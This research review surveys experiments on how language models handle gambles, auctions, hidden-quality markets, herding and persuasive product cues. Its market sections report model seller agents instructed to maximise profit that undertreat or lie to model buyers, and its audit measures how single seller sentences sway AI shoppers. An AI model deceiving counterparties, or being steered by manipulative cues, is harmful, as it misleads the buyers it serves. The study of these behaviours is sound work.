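A preregistered experiment gave the newer models a harder test, with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In each pair of gambles, one offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. In separate sessions, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

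At the lowest reasoning settings, models' choices and prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time. At the highest settings, this still happened 30.7% of the time, and in most of these cases the model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher. A model that compared expected values in both tasks would have ranked the gambles the same way in each.

Reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, so this result is compatible with a pull towards expected value, but it shows that the pull is incomplete and depends on the question. Many of the pairs were nearly equal in expected value, so a little caution was enough to decide the choice. But caution can't explain the prices, because a cautious seller would ask less for the riskier gamble.

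### Three explanations for the pull

One explanation is training, because developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and a choice between gambles resembles those problems. Ge and colleagues tested this by comparing open models with and without training for mathematical reasoning. The table gives their estimate of how decisively each model chose between gains. The estimate is near zero for random choice, and they capped it at 1,000.

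| Model | Trained for mathematical reasoning | Stated odds | List of past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 1,000 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | no | 56 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | yes | 726 | 668 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | no | 215 | 4.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In all three pairs, the model with mathematical training chose much more decisively when the prompt stated the odds, and its choices overall were closer to expected value. Ge and colleagues warn against treating such estimates as precise, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. When the prompt gave a list of outcomes instead, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 lost nearly all of its decisiveness, so what it had learned seems to have depended on the prompt stating the odds.

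It is less clear which part of the training matters. Ge and colleagues examined the models after each later stage and found no systematic effect of the stage that rewards correct answers. They suggest that the two kinds of model may diverge earlier, when developers train them on example responses. The comparison also doesn't show whether the training changes the choice directly or by making the model write more reasoning first.

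Training can push a model towards expected value. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow their formula with β close to zero, and its choices then closely matched those of an investor who barely minds risk. Training it to be more cautious worked similarly well. These results show that a developer can deliberately set a model's attitude to risk, but they leave open whether ordinary training for mathematics has the same effect unintentionally.

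The second explanation is the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for the queue game tell the model to maximise profit, so a model that compares average payoffs could simply be following them. But Tak and colleagues found that thinking models maximised expected gains without being told to. Fish and colleagues' prompt only asked for advice on which of two options to pick, and about half of their models still went by expected value when the prize was $10.

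An instruction of this kind also does little, at least in older models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asking models to answer as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3 percentage points. Giving them a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. Prompts can have a large effect in the other direction, though. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was worth far more than the sure amount.

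All of these tests used gambles or similar questions. Nobody appears to have tested whether the model in the queue game attends more to the other buyers when the profit instruction is removed. The instruction may matter more in that game, since "maximise profit" could lead a model to begin with the payoffs.

A third possibility is that numbers are easier to use than context. The queue game's prompt gives a prior, a price for waiting and two possible values, which can go straight into a formula, but not the probability that a product nobody has ordered is good. A model that starts with the given figures will reach an answer without needing anything else.

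The evidence for this is indirect. Conversational models moved away from expected value when they had to get the odds from a list, and Qwen3-4B avoided a bet whose odds it didn't know. But models don't always follow expected value when the numbers are clearly stated. Fish and colleagues' large gambles state their odds and prizes as clearly as the small ones, yet Claude Opus 5 set the expected value aside because its user could play only once.

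None of these experiments gives models both a stated probability and a contextual clue that should change it. A test could keep the queue game's payoffs and informed buyers the same and vary only how the prompt presents the even odds, for instance as a number or as a description of past products. If models used the queue more when the prompt gave no number, that would support the third explanation over the other two.

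### The right formula with the wrong odds

The error in the queue game is calculating expected value with the stated prior after a signal has made that prior out of date, not maximising expected value itself. The same error can occur in a simple bet.

A ticket costs $1.00 and pays $3.50 if a hidden coin came up heads. At even odds the ticket is worth $1.75, so a buyer should take it. Now suppose the seller has already offered it to another customer, who declined. That customer had a 50% chance of having seen the coin. Customers who have seen it buy only if it is heads, and those who haven't buy half the time.

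If the coin is heads, the other customer declines only by not having seen it and then happening to say no, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it is tails, the customer declines for certain after seeing it and half the time otherwise, for a total of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The chance of heads after a refusal is therefore

1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 3/4) = 25%.

The ticket is now worth 0.25 × $3.50, or about $0.88, so the buyer should refuse it. A model that still calculates $1.75 has multiplied correctly but will lose about $0.12 on average by buying the ticket.

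A test made up only of plain gambles can't reveal this error, because a model will use the stated odds and get full marks whether or not it ever looks for signals.

Making the model more cautious wouldn't fix the error either. A sufficiently cautious model would correctly refuse the ticket after the other customer declined. But if the other customer had bought it, the chance of heads would be 75% and the ticket would be worth about $2.63. A model that refused out of general caution could well refuse in that case too.

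## Can models infer what other people know from what they do?

A refusal lowered the odds of heads in the ticket example, and an acceptance can be bad news too. Suppose a buyer wants to take over a company that is worth v to its owner, where v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows v, but the buyer doesn't. The company is worth 1.5v to the buyer, who would run it better. The buyer makes a single bid, and the owner accepts if the bid is at least v. Samuelson and Bazerman studied this problem in 1985.

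A buyer who follows the payoff-only rule reasons that the company is worth 50 to its owner on average, so it is worth 75 to the buyer. A bid of 60 seems to gain 15 whenever the owner accepts. But the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. The companies the buyer gets are therefore worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 15 after paying 60.

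The same happens with any bid b up to 100. If the owner accepts, v averages b/2, so the company is worth an average of 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b to the buyer, who loses b/4 on average. The owner accepts with probability b/100, and a rejected bid costs nothing, so the average loss over all bids is b/4 × b/100 = b²/400.

| Bid | Chance the owner accepts | Average worth to the buyer if so | Average result per accepted bid | Average result per bid made | Result the payoff-only buyer expects per bid made |
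|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 15 | −5 | −1 | +11 |
| 37.5 | 37.5% | 28.1 | −9.4 | −3.5 | +14.1 |
| 60 | 60% | 45 | −15 | −9 | +9 |
| 75 | 75% | 56.3 | −18.8 | −14.1 | 0 |

The best bid is zero, even though any company worth something would be worth more to the buyer. A positive bid would be worth making only if the buyer could more than double the company's value.

This is the *winner's curse*, in which people overpay because they ignore what winning, or having an offer accepted, reveals about the item. In the queue problem, a consumer sees the wait before deciding. The buyer of the company instead has to imagine the owner accepting and work out what that would mean, and this difference may matter a great deal.

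### Predicting an action without learning from it

People have made this mistake in laboratory experiments for decades. One explanation is that they understand other people's behaviour but don't connect it with what those people know. Eyster and Rabin formalized this idea in 2005 in a theory called cursed equilibrium. A *cursed* player correctly predicts how often others will take each action and how likely each possible value is, but treats the two as unrelated.

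In the company problem, a fully cursed buyer knows that 60% of owners will accept a bid of 60 and that the average company is worth 75 to the buyer. The buyer therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 15 = 9 per bid. Although the buyer correctly predicts how often owners will accept, a bid of 60 loses 9 on average. This buyer would consider 37.5 the best bid.

A player can also be partly cursed. The theory then takes a weighted average of the correct and cursed calculations, with a weight between 0 and 1 on the cursed one. In the queue game, a weight of 1 produces the payoff-only rule, because the buyer puts the chance of high value at 50% however long the wait is. In the solved game, ordering at three weeks is worth 4.50 under the correct calculation and 2.75 under the cursed one, so a buyer refuses if the weight is above about 0.29. But at one week the two values are 4.22 and 4.75, so the buyer orders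 at any weight. Cursedness therefore can't explain why so many people refused at one week. It describes GPT-4o's written calculations in that game better than it describes the human participants.

Cursed equilibrium also assumes that players know how others behave. This is odd for people who keep making the same mistake, because anyone with enough experience to know how others behave should also have noticed their own losses. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) removes this assumption. Its players only need to believe that others respond to incentives, and they draw no conclusions from what others do. This suits decisions that people make once, such as buying a company, and a language model that gets a single prompt and no feedback.

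Cohen and Li test the theory against data that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Holt and Sherman had people bid for companies, with a computer playing the owner, and varied the range of values the companies could have.

| Value to the owner | Most profitable bid | Cursed bid | What people bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | more than the cursed bid |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | less than the cursed bid |
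| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | roughly 2.00 |

The middle row is the most informative because optimism or a love of winning could explain overbidding in the top row, but not underbidding here. Raising the bid attracts owners of better companies, which improves what the buyer can expect to receive. A buyer who ignores this considers only the higher price and bids too little. The mistake also reduces earnings only slightly in this experiment, as it did in the queue game. In each of the first two rows, the most profitable bid earns 0.125 on average and the cursed bid earns 0.107.

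Common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, give similar results. In 1997 Avery and Kagel had two people bid for an item worth x + y, where each person saw only one of the two numbers. Each number was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4, and the winner paid the loser's bid. Someone who saw x and ignored what winning revealed would bid x + 2.5, the item's average value for that x. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person bids twice the number they saw, because if the bids are about equal, the other person's number is probably about equal too.

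Inexperienced bidders followed the line 1.13x + 2.64, which Avery and Kagel could not distinguish statistically from the cursed bid. Someone who saw 1.5 bid about 4.3, above the equilibrium bid of 3.0, while someone who saw 3.5 bid about 6.6, below the equilibrium bid of 7.0. As bidders gained experience, their bids moved only slowly towards the equilibrium.

Professional practice doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and Li describe a laboratory auction in which managers of construction firms did no better than students, though bidding was part of the managers' job. The managers may have relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't carry over to a new setting.

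### A card in place of the seller

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) found that people still bid too much for the company when a card replaced its owner. The card carried a value from 0 to 99, and the bidder got the company only if the bid was at least as high as that value. Nobody else took part, so misjudging the owner could not explain the overbidding.

Charness and Levin then simplified the task to two possible values and presented it as a choice among lotteries, with the outcomes of each bid spelled out. This largely removed the overbidding. The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in *contingent reasoning*, working out what would be true if a certain event happened, which participants didn't have to do in the lottery version.

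This narrows the possible explanations. In level-k theories, for instance, a player assumes that others act in some simple way, perhaps at random, and chooses the best response. A buyer who thinks the owner accepts or rejects at random would not treat an acceptance as bad news, and would behave just like a cursed buyer. But a buyer who has just read a card's rule can't think that the card accepts or rejects at random.

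Wrong beliefs about others still seem to play some part when people face real opponents. Koch and Penczynski studied common-value auctions and concluded that a good model has to relax two assumptions: that bidders hold consistent beliefs and that they condition correctly on winning. Very few of their participants reached a decision based on beliefs about the others.

Skill at probability also matters, though it isn't the only skill involved. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) used tasks with coloured cards to measure separately how well people revise probabilities by Bayes' rule and how well they reason when no probabilities are needed. The same people then bid in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody stops it. Both abilities reduced the winner's curse, and so did a visible running clock. While the price falls and nobody else stops it, a bidder can see that the others don't think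 the item is worth that much.

The card experiment suggests a control for language models that the queue studies lacked. Researchers could replace the earlier buyers in the queue with a machine that lengthens the wait more often when the product is good, keeping the probabilities at every wait the same. If a model still wrote "4.00 − 1.00 + 1.75", its difficulty would be with conditioning on an event, but if it started to use the wait to judge the product, the difficulty would be specific to other buyers.

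### Auctions with model bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, last updated September 2026) ran a common-value auction with language models as bidders. They drew the item's true value from a range of 20 to 29 dollars. Each bidder saw this value plus a private error of up to 20 dollars in either direction, wrote a short plan, and submitted one sealed bid. In the prompt, the researchers explained how the errors arose and told the bidder to maximise expected profit.

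The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The table shows what the winning copies of GPT-4o earned when four to seven copies bid.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who made money | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
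| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

This is the pattern expected from bidders who don't allow enough for what winning reveals. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of bidders. With errors of up to 20, the highest of four estimates is 12 above the true value on average, and the highest of seven is 15 above. People showed the same trend in an experiment that Kagel and Levin published in 1986. Winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, although the stakes and the errors were different.

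But the prices show a cruder mistake. The true value averages 24.50, so an average loss of 5.55 means the winner paid about 30 on average. The prompt gave the range of possible values, and the highest was 29. A bidder who noticed this would never have bid 30, whatever they thought about the other bidders.

Most of the private estimates were also useless. An estimate of 35 told a bidder nothing about the true value, because every value from 20 to 29 was equally compatible with it. The same is true of any estimate from 9 to 40, a range that includes about 78% of all estimates. A careful bidder would have ignored these estimates and started from 24.50, the midpoint of the possible values. GPT-4o evidently discounted its estimates heavily, since the highest of the seven averaged around 39.50 and the winner paid about 30, but it didn't discount them enough. Its losses therefore came partly from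 failing to combine an estimate with the stated odds. Using a wider range of true values would separate that error from neglecting what winning reveals.

The gap between the two auction formats is also weak evidence about inference. If bidders made the same bids in both formats, the winner would still lose less in the second-price auction, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid. People also lose less in that format, and so did all five models in the study.

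The comparison with auctions for *private* values is more useful. In those auctions, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, so other people's bids add no information about it. These auctions correspond to the queue game with no informed consumers. Shah and colleagues measured how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. For common values, they based the measure on profits, so the last two columns of the next table aren't strictly comparable with the first two.

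| Bidder | Private value, first-price | Private value, second-price | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, so it can evidently work out how far below that value to bid in a first-price auction. When the item had the same uncertain value for every bidder, the model's errors were still substantial, though at most about half the size of GPT-4o's. Reasoning helped in both cases, and the model fell well short only when it had to learn something from winning or from a noisy estimate.

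GPT-5-mini also came closer to the benchmark than people did in all four columns. The figures for people were reconstructed from older experiments with different rules, so the sizes of the gaps are only rough. GPT-5-mini is the newest model Shah and colleagues tested, and stronger models have come out since. Their common-value result for it is based on 30 bids in each format.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

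A car owner who takes a noisy engine to a garage often can't tell whether it needed a new part or a small adjustment. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing all the buyers and sellers. Each of four buyers was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.60.

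In one version, the seller had to charge for the treatment actually provided, so a buyer could infer from the two prices what the seller was likely to do. A seller who charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 2 on the cheap one and 1 on the expensive one. A seller who cares about profit will therefore always provide the cheap treatment. It works half the time, so a buyer can expect 5 − 4 = 1 and should stay out.

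Erlei and Meub varied the sellers' instructions, which the buyers could not see. The table shows average prices when the market met only once, and the buyer's average payoff if each seller provides whatever is more profitable.

| Sellers' instruction | Price, cheap / expensive | Seller's margin, cheap / expensive | Buyer's expected payoff | Buyers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 4 / 7 | 2 / 1 | 1 | all |
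| Maximise own payoff | 5 / 9 | 3 / 3 | 3 if honest, 0 if always cheap | none |
| Be fair to the buyer | 6 / 8 | 4 / 2 | −1 | none |
| Maximise the total payoff | 2 / 3 | 0 / −3 | 3 | all |

The buyers made their clearest mistake in the top row, where all of them bought even though the margins gave sellers an incentive to undertreat them. Those sellers cheated widely. In the second row, equal margins gave sellers no reason to prefer either treatment. Standard theory assumes that such sellers are honest, but these often weren't, so a suspicious buyer could reasonably decline to buy.

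The buyers' choices in all four rows fit a simpler rule than trusting every seller or studying the margins, which is to buy if the prices are low. If they had trusted every seller, they would have bought in all four rows, because honest treatment at any of these prices pays more than 1.60, and if they had studied the margins, they would have refused in the top row. Erlei and Meub also conclude from the wider experiment that the buyers used price levels as their cue and did not consider what the difference between cost and price implied about the seller.

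The models could understand the rules, since GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly. The prompt also told each player to find a strategy and plan ahead. They probably failed to infer the seller's incentives from the seller's prices.

Experience did not reliably lead buyers to make this inference. In a 16-round version with no rule requiring sellers to charge for the treatment they provided, prices fell, and almost all buyers were in the market from the fourth round on. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff kept undertreating them. When buyers could recognise individual sellers from round to round, the four buyers together earned $55 over the whole game, compared with the roughly $102 they would have earned by staying out. They earned $160 when they could not recognise sellers, so recognition seemed to leave them worse off. The effect was reversed when sellers had no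 stated goal, with buyers earning $184 with recognition and $103 without it.

People also find these markets difficult, but they behave differently in them. Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 human experiment with the same set-up. In the model markets, more buyers took part, prices were lower and a few sellers got more of the trade. Rules that helped people, such as letting buyers verify the treatment, helped the models less consistently.

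Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied a market for ordinary goods whose quality was hidden from buyers. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the seller's ratings, the price, and whether the product came with a *warrant*, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer proves the advertisement false. The platform fixed the price for each advertised quality, so the price gave buyers no information beyond what was in the advertisement.

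A seller earned $6 per item by lying, compared with $4 for honestly selling a good product. If the seller had attached a warrant and a buyer challenged the lie, it cost the seller $2. An honest seller loses nothing by attaching a warrant, so a warrant is good evidence of honesty, and a buyer should be wary when there isn't one.

When sellers could offer warrants, the average number of sales in a run rose from 357 to 462, and false listings that sold fell from 46 to 14. Lei and colleagues suggest that buyers treated the warrant as a sign of credibility, but the payoffs offer a simpler explanation. A deceived buyer lost $4 without a warrant. With one, the buyer could challenge the seller for $1 and collect the $8 deposit, ending up $3 ahead. A buyer who only compared payoffs would therefore also favour warranted goods, without considering why a seller would offer a warrant. A warrant that punished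 the seller but paid the buyer nothing would properly test whether buyers infer credibility from the offer.

### Following the crowd

In other experiments, the prompt states how many others have made a choice. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built social networks in which each member was a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared the post.

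The model almost never shared a post that few of its contacts had shared, and almost always shared one that all of them had. The number of contacts who had shared a post also mattered, even when the proportion was the same. The model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

That could be sensible inference. Suppose 30% of contacts share a good post and 10% share a bad one, independently of each other, and the two kinds are equally common. Seeing 2 of 10 share then gives odds of

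(0.3/0.1)² × (0.7/0.9)⁸ ≈ 1.2 to 1

that the post is good, a chance of about 55%. Seeing 20 of 100 raises those odds to the tenth power, about 6.5 to 1, or 87%. The proportion is the same, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence.

This behaviour could just as well be imitation, or a response to a large number. The model was prompted to act as a user trying to maximise engagement, and a widely shared post is likely to engage others whether or not it is any good. The prompt included nothing about what the contacts knew, and no hidden fact that their sharing could reveal. When the model had many contacts, its chance of sharing sometimes fell slightly as more of them shared, which is hard to explain as learning from evidence.

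Unlike the queue game, this experiment did not vary what the others might know. A test that did would tell the model in some trials that its contacts had checked the post's claims, and in others that they had shared the post without reading it. A model that imitates its contacts would respond the same way in both cases.

Larger models follow crowds as well. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment on music downloads for 13 models. Copies of a model took turns picking four of 48 new songs by title, reading the lyrics, and deciding which to recommend. In some runs they saw how many recommendations each song already had. Other runs showed them only the titles, to measure what the model recommended without knowing the earlier choices.

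Every model's recommendations changed from those it made without seeing the counts. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. Reasoning models shifted much less than the others, and GPT-5 shifted about as much as people did when popular songs came first. Part of the gap may come from the task, because people listened to the music and chose what to download, while the models read lyrics.

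A sensible reader could use the counts to decide which lyrics to read. The earlier agents had read the songs they recommended, so a high count is some evidence of quality. But an early lead depends heavily on who went first, and later agents who only look at the leaders add little new evidence. In 15 of the 16 human runs, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The models did not consistently correct in this way.

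Hashemi and colleagues also found explicit references to popularity in every DeepSeek-R1 reasoning trace they examined. Its reasoning therefore included what others had done, unlike GPT-4o's traces in the queue game. But it may have given the counts too much weight, as the older DeepSeek model possibly did with long waits in that game.

The way an experiment presents the crowd can produce some of this behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a herding test in which the prompt had listed how many peers chose each answer. When the models instead had to learn each other's views from a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some set-ups vanished. The paper suggests that models recognise the original wording as a psychology experiment and give the expected response. Alternatively, they may find it harder to count opinions in a conversation than to read a total. A queue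 quoted in weeks poses a similar difficulty, because the buyer has to work out from the wait how many people are in it.

Models can also fail to benefit from information from others. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) describes agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and can also learn from their peers. A simple programmed rule earned about 26 more points over 100 rounds with access to peers than without, which showed that peers were worth learning from. But GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, earned only about half as much reward per token when it could learn from peers as it did alone. Copying bad options did not cause this drop.

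### How well people learn from others

People tend to make the opposite error when they have information of their own. *Do We Follow Others When We Should* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments in which participants with private hints chose in turn, like the diners choosing a restaurant. When earlier choices made it best for participants to go against their own hint, they failed to do so most of the time. A rational participant would switch once their hint was more than 50% likely to be wrong, but the average participant switched only when that chance was above 67%.

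According to the working-paper version of Weizsäcker's review, participants in those situations earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than they would have by guessing.

Researchers disagree about the size of the failure. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the prior and the quality of the hints from the data, although the experimenters had announced both. According to the replication record in FORRT's *Do We Follow Others when We Should*, when Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values instead, people still fell short of rational learning, but by significantly less.

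People ignore others in the restaurant experiments but read a lot into an empty line in the queue game. Two differences may explain this. An uninformed consumer in the queue game has no private hint to rely on. The queue players also knew that some of the others might have seen the true value, while everyone in the restaurant experiments had only an imperfect hint. The studies don't show which difference matters more.

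Copying other people can help even when their choices provide no new evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), groups of eight people had to guess whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, and everyone could see all the balls drawn so far. Other people's guesses therefore added no evidence, and a perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from them. Participants still did better when they could see the guesses, presumably because some had trouble drawing a conclusion from the raw data and could use someone else's instead.

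## Which cues do AI shoppers respond to?

Consumers in the queue game have to infer what other buyers may have known. A product page often provides this kind of information directly, such as how many people bought the product, how they rated it or which experts recommend it. AI shoppers respond strongly to such information, often more strongly than people do. This helps their users only if the information should change a buyer's mind.

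Some cues are evidence of quality. If a shop truthfully labels a coffee machine as having the highest customer satisfaction, a buyer should think better of the machine, because its owners know how well it works. Other cues merely persuade. For example, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same return rate, so the wording shouldn't affect which product a buyer prefers.

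### A treat or a replacement

A cue can also concern the shopper. Someone who describes a purchase as a treat probably wants something nicer than someone who is replacing a worn-out tool. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* tests how 12 models respond to such cues, using a benchmark of about 140,000 questions. Each question opens with a sentence suggesting that the purchase is for either pleasure or practical use, then offers a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a battery toothbrush for $7.99 and a rechargeable one for $24.99.

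| Type of cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about the product, considering an upgrade | Replacing an old one without overpaying |
| Shop page | Specialist page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card, keeping any unspent balance | Checking account, keeping any unspent balance |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
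| Focus | What the product would be like to use | How to complete the purchase, and the tradeoffs |

All 12 models chose the premium product more often under the pleasure cues, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Justification had the largest effect. Calling the purchase a treat rather than ordinary multiplied the rate of premium choices by about 3.5. Payment had the smallest effect, and a gift card raised the rate by 36%.

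Much of this may be good service, since a user who wants to avoid overpaying has practically asked for the cheaper product. Responding to a gift card is harder to defend. The user keeps any money left on the card, so the premium product costs them as much as it would from a checking account. People also spend more freely with gift cards, so a model that responds to one may be matching human behavior without choosing well.

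With no cue, the models' choices were much closer to those under the pleasure cues than to those under the practical ones. Most of the difference between the two kinds of cue therefore came from the practical cues, which shifted the models away from a default preference for premium products.

The benchmark also tests how the cues work, using a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. In this theory, a buyer chooses the premium product if

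weight on quality × extra quality > weight on price × extra price.

A pleasure cue reminds a buyer of past purchases made for pleasure, which raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on price. The buyer should then mind a price rise less and care more about an improvement in quality. A model could make the same choices more crudely, by favouring the premium product by a fixed amount whenever it sees a pleasure cue. The cue would then not change how the model responds to changes in price and quality.

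To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers varied the price and quality of the premium product. Ten of the models provided the probabilities required for this analysis, giving 50 combinations of model and cue type. In only 26% of these combinations, both weights shifted as the theory predicts for people. Both shifted the opposite way in 12%, and only one shifted as predicted in the remaining 62%.

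If a coin toss had decided the direction of each shift, we would expect 25%, 25% and 50%. The models therefore matched the human pattern about as often as chance would. But they responded sensibly to price and quality in general. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised that share by 44 points.

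Nobody has given people the same questions. The human pattern comes from the theory and earlier experiments, so some people might fail this test too.

The researchers also switched thinking on in four Qwen 3 models. This strengthened the cues' effect on choices in two of the models and did not weaken it in the others. Thinking produced the human pattern of weights in all four models for one type of cue, the shopper's focus, which is close to an instruction about what to consider. For the other four types, its effect was inconsistent. So reasoning may help a model follow a stated priority more reliably than it helps the model infer one from a hint.

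### Paying for a better-rated hotel

A hotel's review score resembles a queue in that it reflects what earlier guests learned, but a buyer doesn't have to work out what it means. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models make 3,600 choices among New York hotel rooms that differed in price, review score, star rating and other features. Kireyev estimated the weight each model gave to each feature, then calculated how much more per night the model would pay for one extra point of review score, out of ten, on a $250 room:

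premium = weight on review score ÷ weight on price × $250.

Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the premium ranged from $68 to $1,071. Kireyev's estimates for people, derived from published studies of hotel prices and bookings, ranged from zero to about $61. Those studies measured different things in different ways, but the gap is large.

The models normally answered with a single letter. When Kireyev had five of them reason in writing first, the premium fell in all five.

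| Model | Premium without reasoning | Premium with reasoning | Weight on price | Weight on review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $147 | 0.80 → 1.73 | 3.25 → 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $281 | 2.57 → 3.73 | 4.74 → 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $176 | 4.34 → 3.52 | 3.69 → 2.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $56 | 1.56 → 1.99 | 0.80 → 0.45 |
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $37 | 5.56 → 2.01 | 1.56 → 0.30 |

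With or without reasoning, all five models were more likely to choose cheaper rooms and better-reviewed ones. Phi-4 Mini's very large starting figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $216, and comes mostly from the model's low weight on price.

The falling premiums fit the idea that reasoning makes a model focus more on amounts of money, as it often did in choices between gambles. But they don't show that the models compared payoffs. The prompt doesn't specify how much a better review score is worth to the guest, so there is no expected payoff to calculate and no correct premium. The weight on price also fell in two of the five models, but this is hard to interpret because both models chose less consistently, which shrinks all the weights.

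We also can't say whether the lower premiums were an improvement. Reasoning may have led the models to neglect what earlier guests had learned, or it may have stopped them from exaggerating it. It did bring the premiums closer to the human estimates.

Describing the client as value-conscious had the opposite effect. Kireyev gave six models this description, and all six became willing to pay more for a better review score. Gemma2 9B's premium rose from $70 to $215. This would have badly served a client who wanted to save money, though "value-conscious" can also mean wanting quality for the price.

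### What a seller's sentence is worth

Sellers write much of the text that a shopping agent reads. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a product description is worth to a seller. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. If the price is then 13% higher, the sentence has offset a 13% increase.

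The audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models shopping for headphones and coffee machines. The table shows GPT-4o's results for headphones, with each percentage converted into dollars for a $130 pair.

| Sentence | Price increase it offset | On a $130 product |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | $1 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | $2 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | $17 |
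| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | $28 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | $26 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $2 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," when the other product has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | $29 |

Raising the price reveals differences that don't appear when the products cost the same. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product 95% of the time when told only a few were left, but only 72% of the time when told that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it. Yet the low-stock claim made up for hardly any extra cost, while the claim about buyers keeping the product made up for more than any other sentence in the table.

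GPT-4o did respond to whether a claim was relevant. A recommendation from audio experts offset less than 2% when it appeared on a coffee machine, compared with about 22% for one from suitable experts. GPT-4o also ignored some wording changes that left the facts the same, such as replacing a percentage with a fraction. But it responded most strongly to the wording of the return rate, which gave it no reason to prefer either product.

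The models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet gave up the recommended headphones once they cost 1.6% more, and it avoided products with only a few left, choosing them 19% of the time at equal prices. The wording of the return rate did not affect Llama-3.3-70B's choices. Nova Micro still preferred the best-selling product at more than double the price, but this is weak evidence that the best-seller sentence had a strong effect, because Nova Micro hardly responded to price.

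The exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between cues. Rephrasing the task changed some percentages by up to 8 percentage points, and the audit used only six pairs of products in each category. The models also had to answer with one word, so the results can't show whether reasoning would have made them more sceptical.

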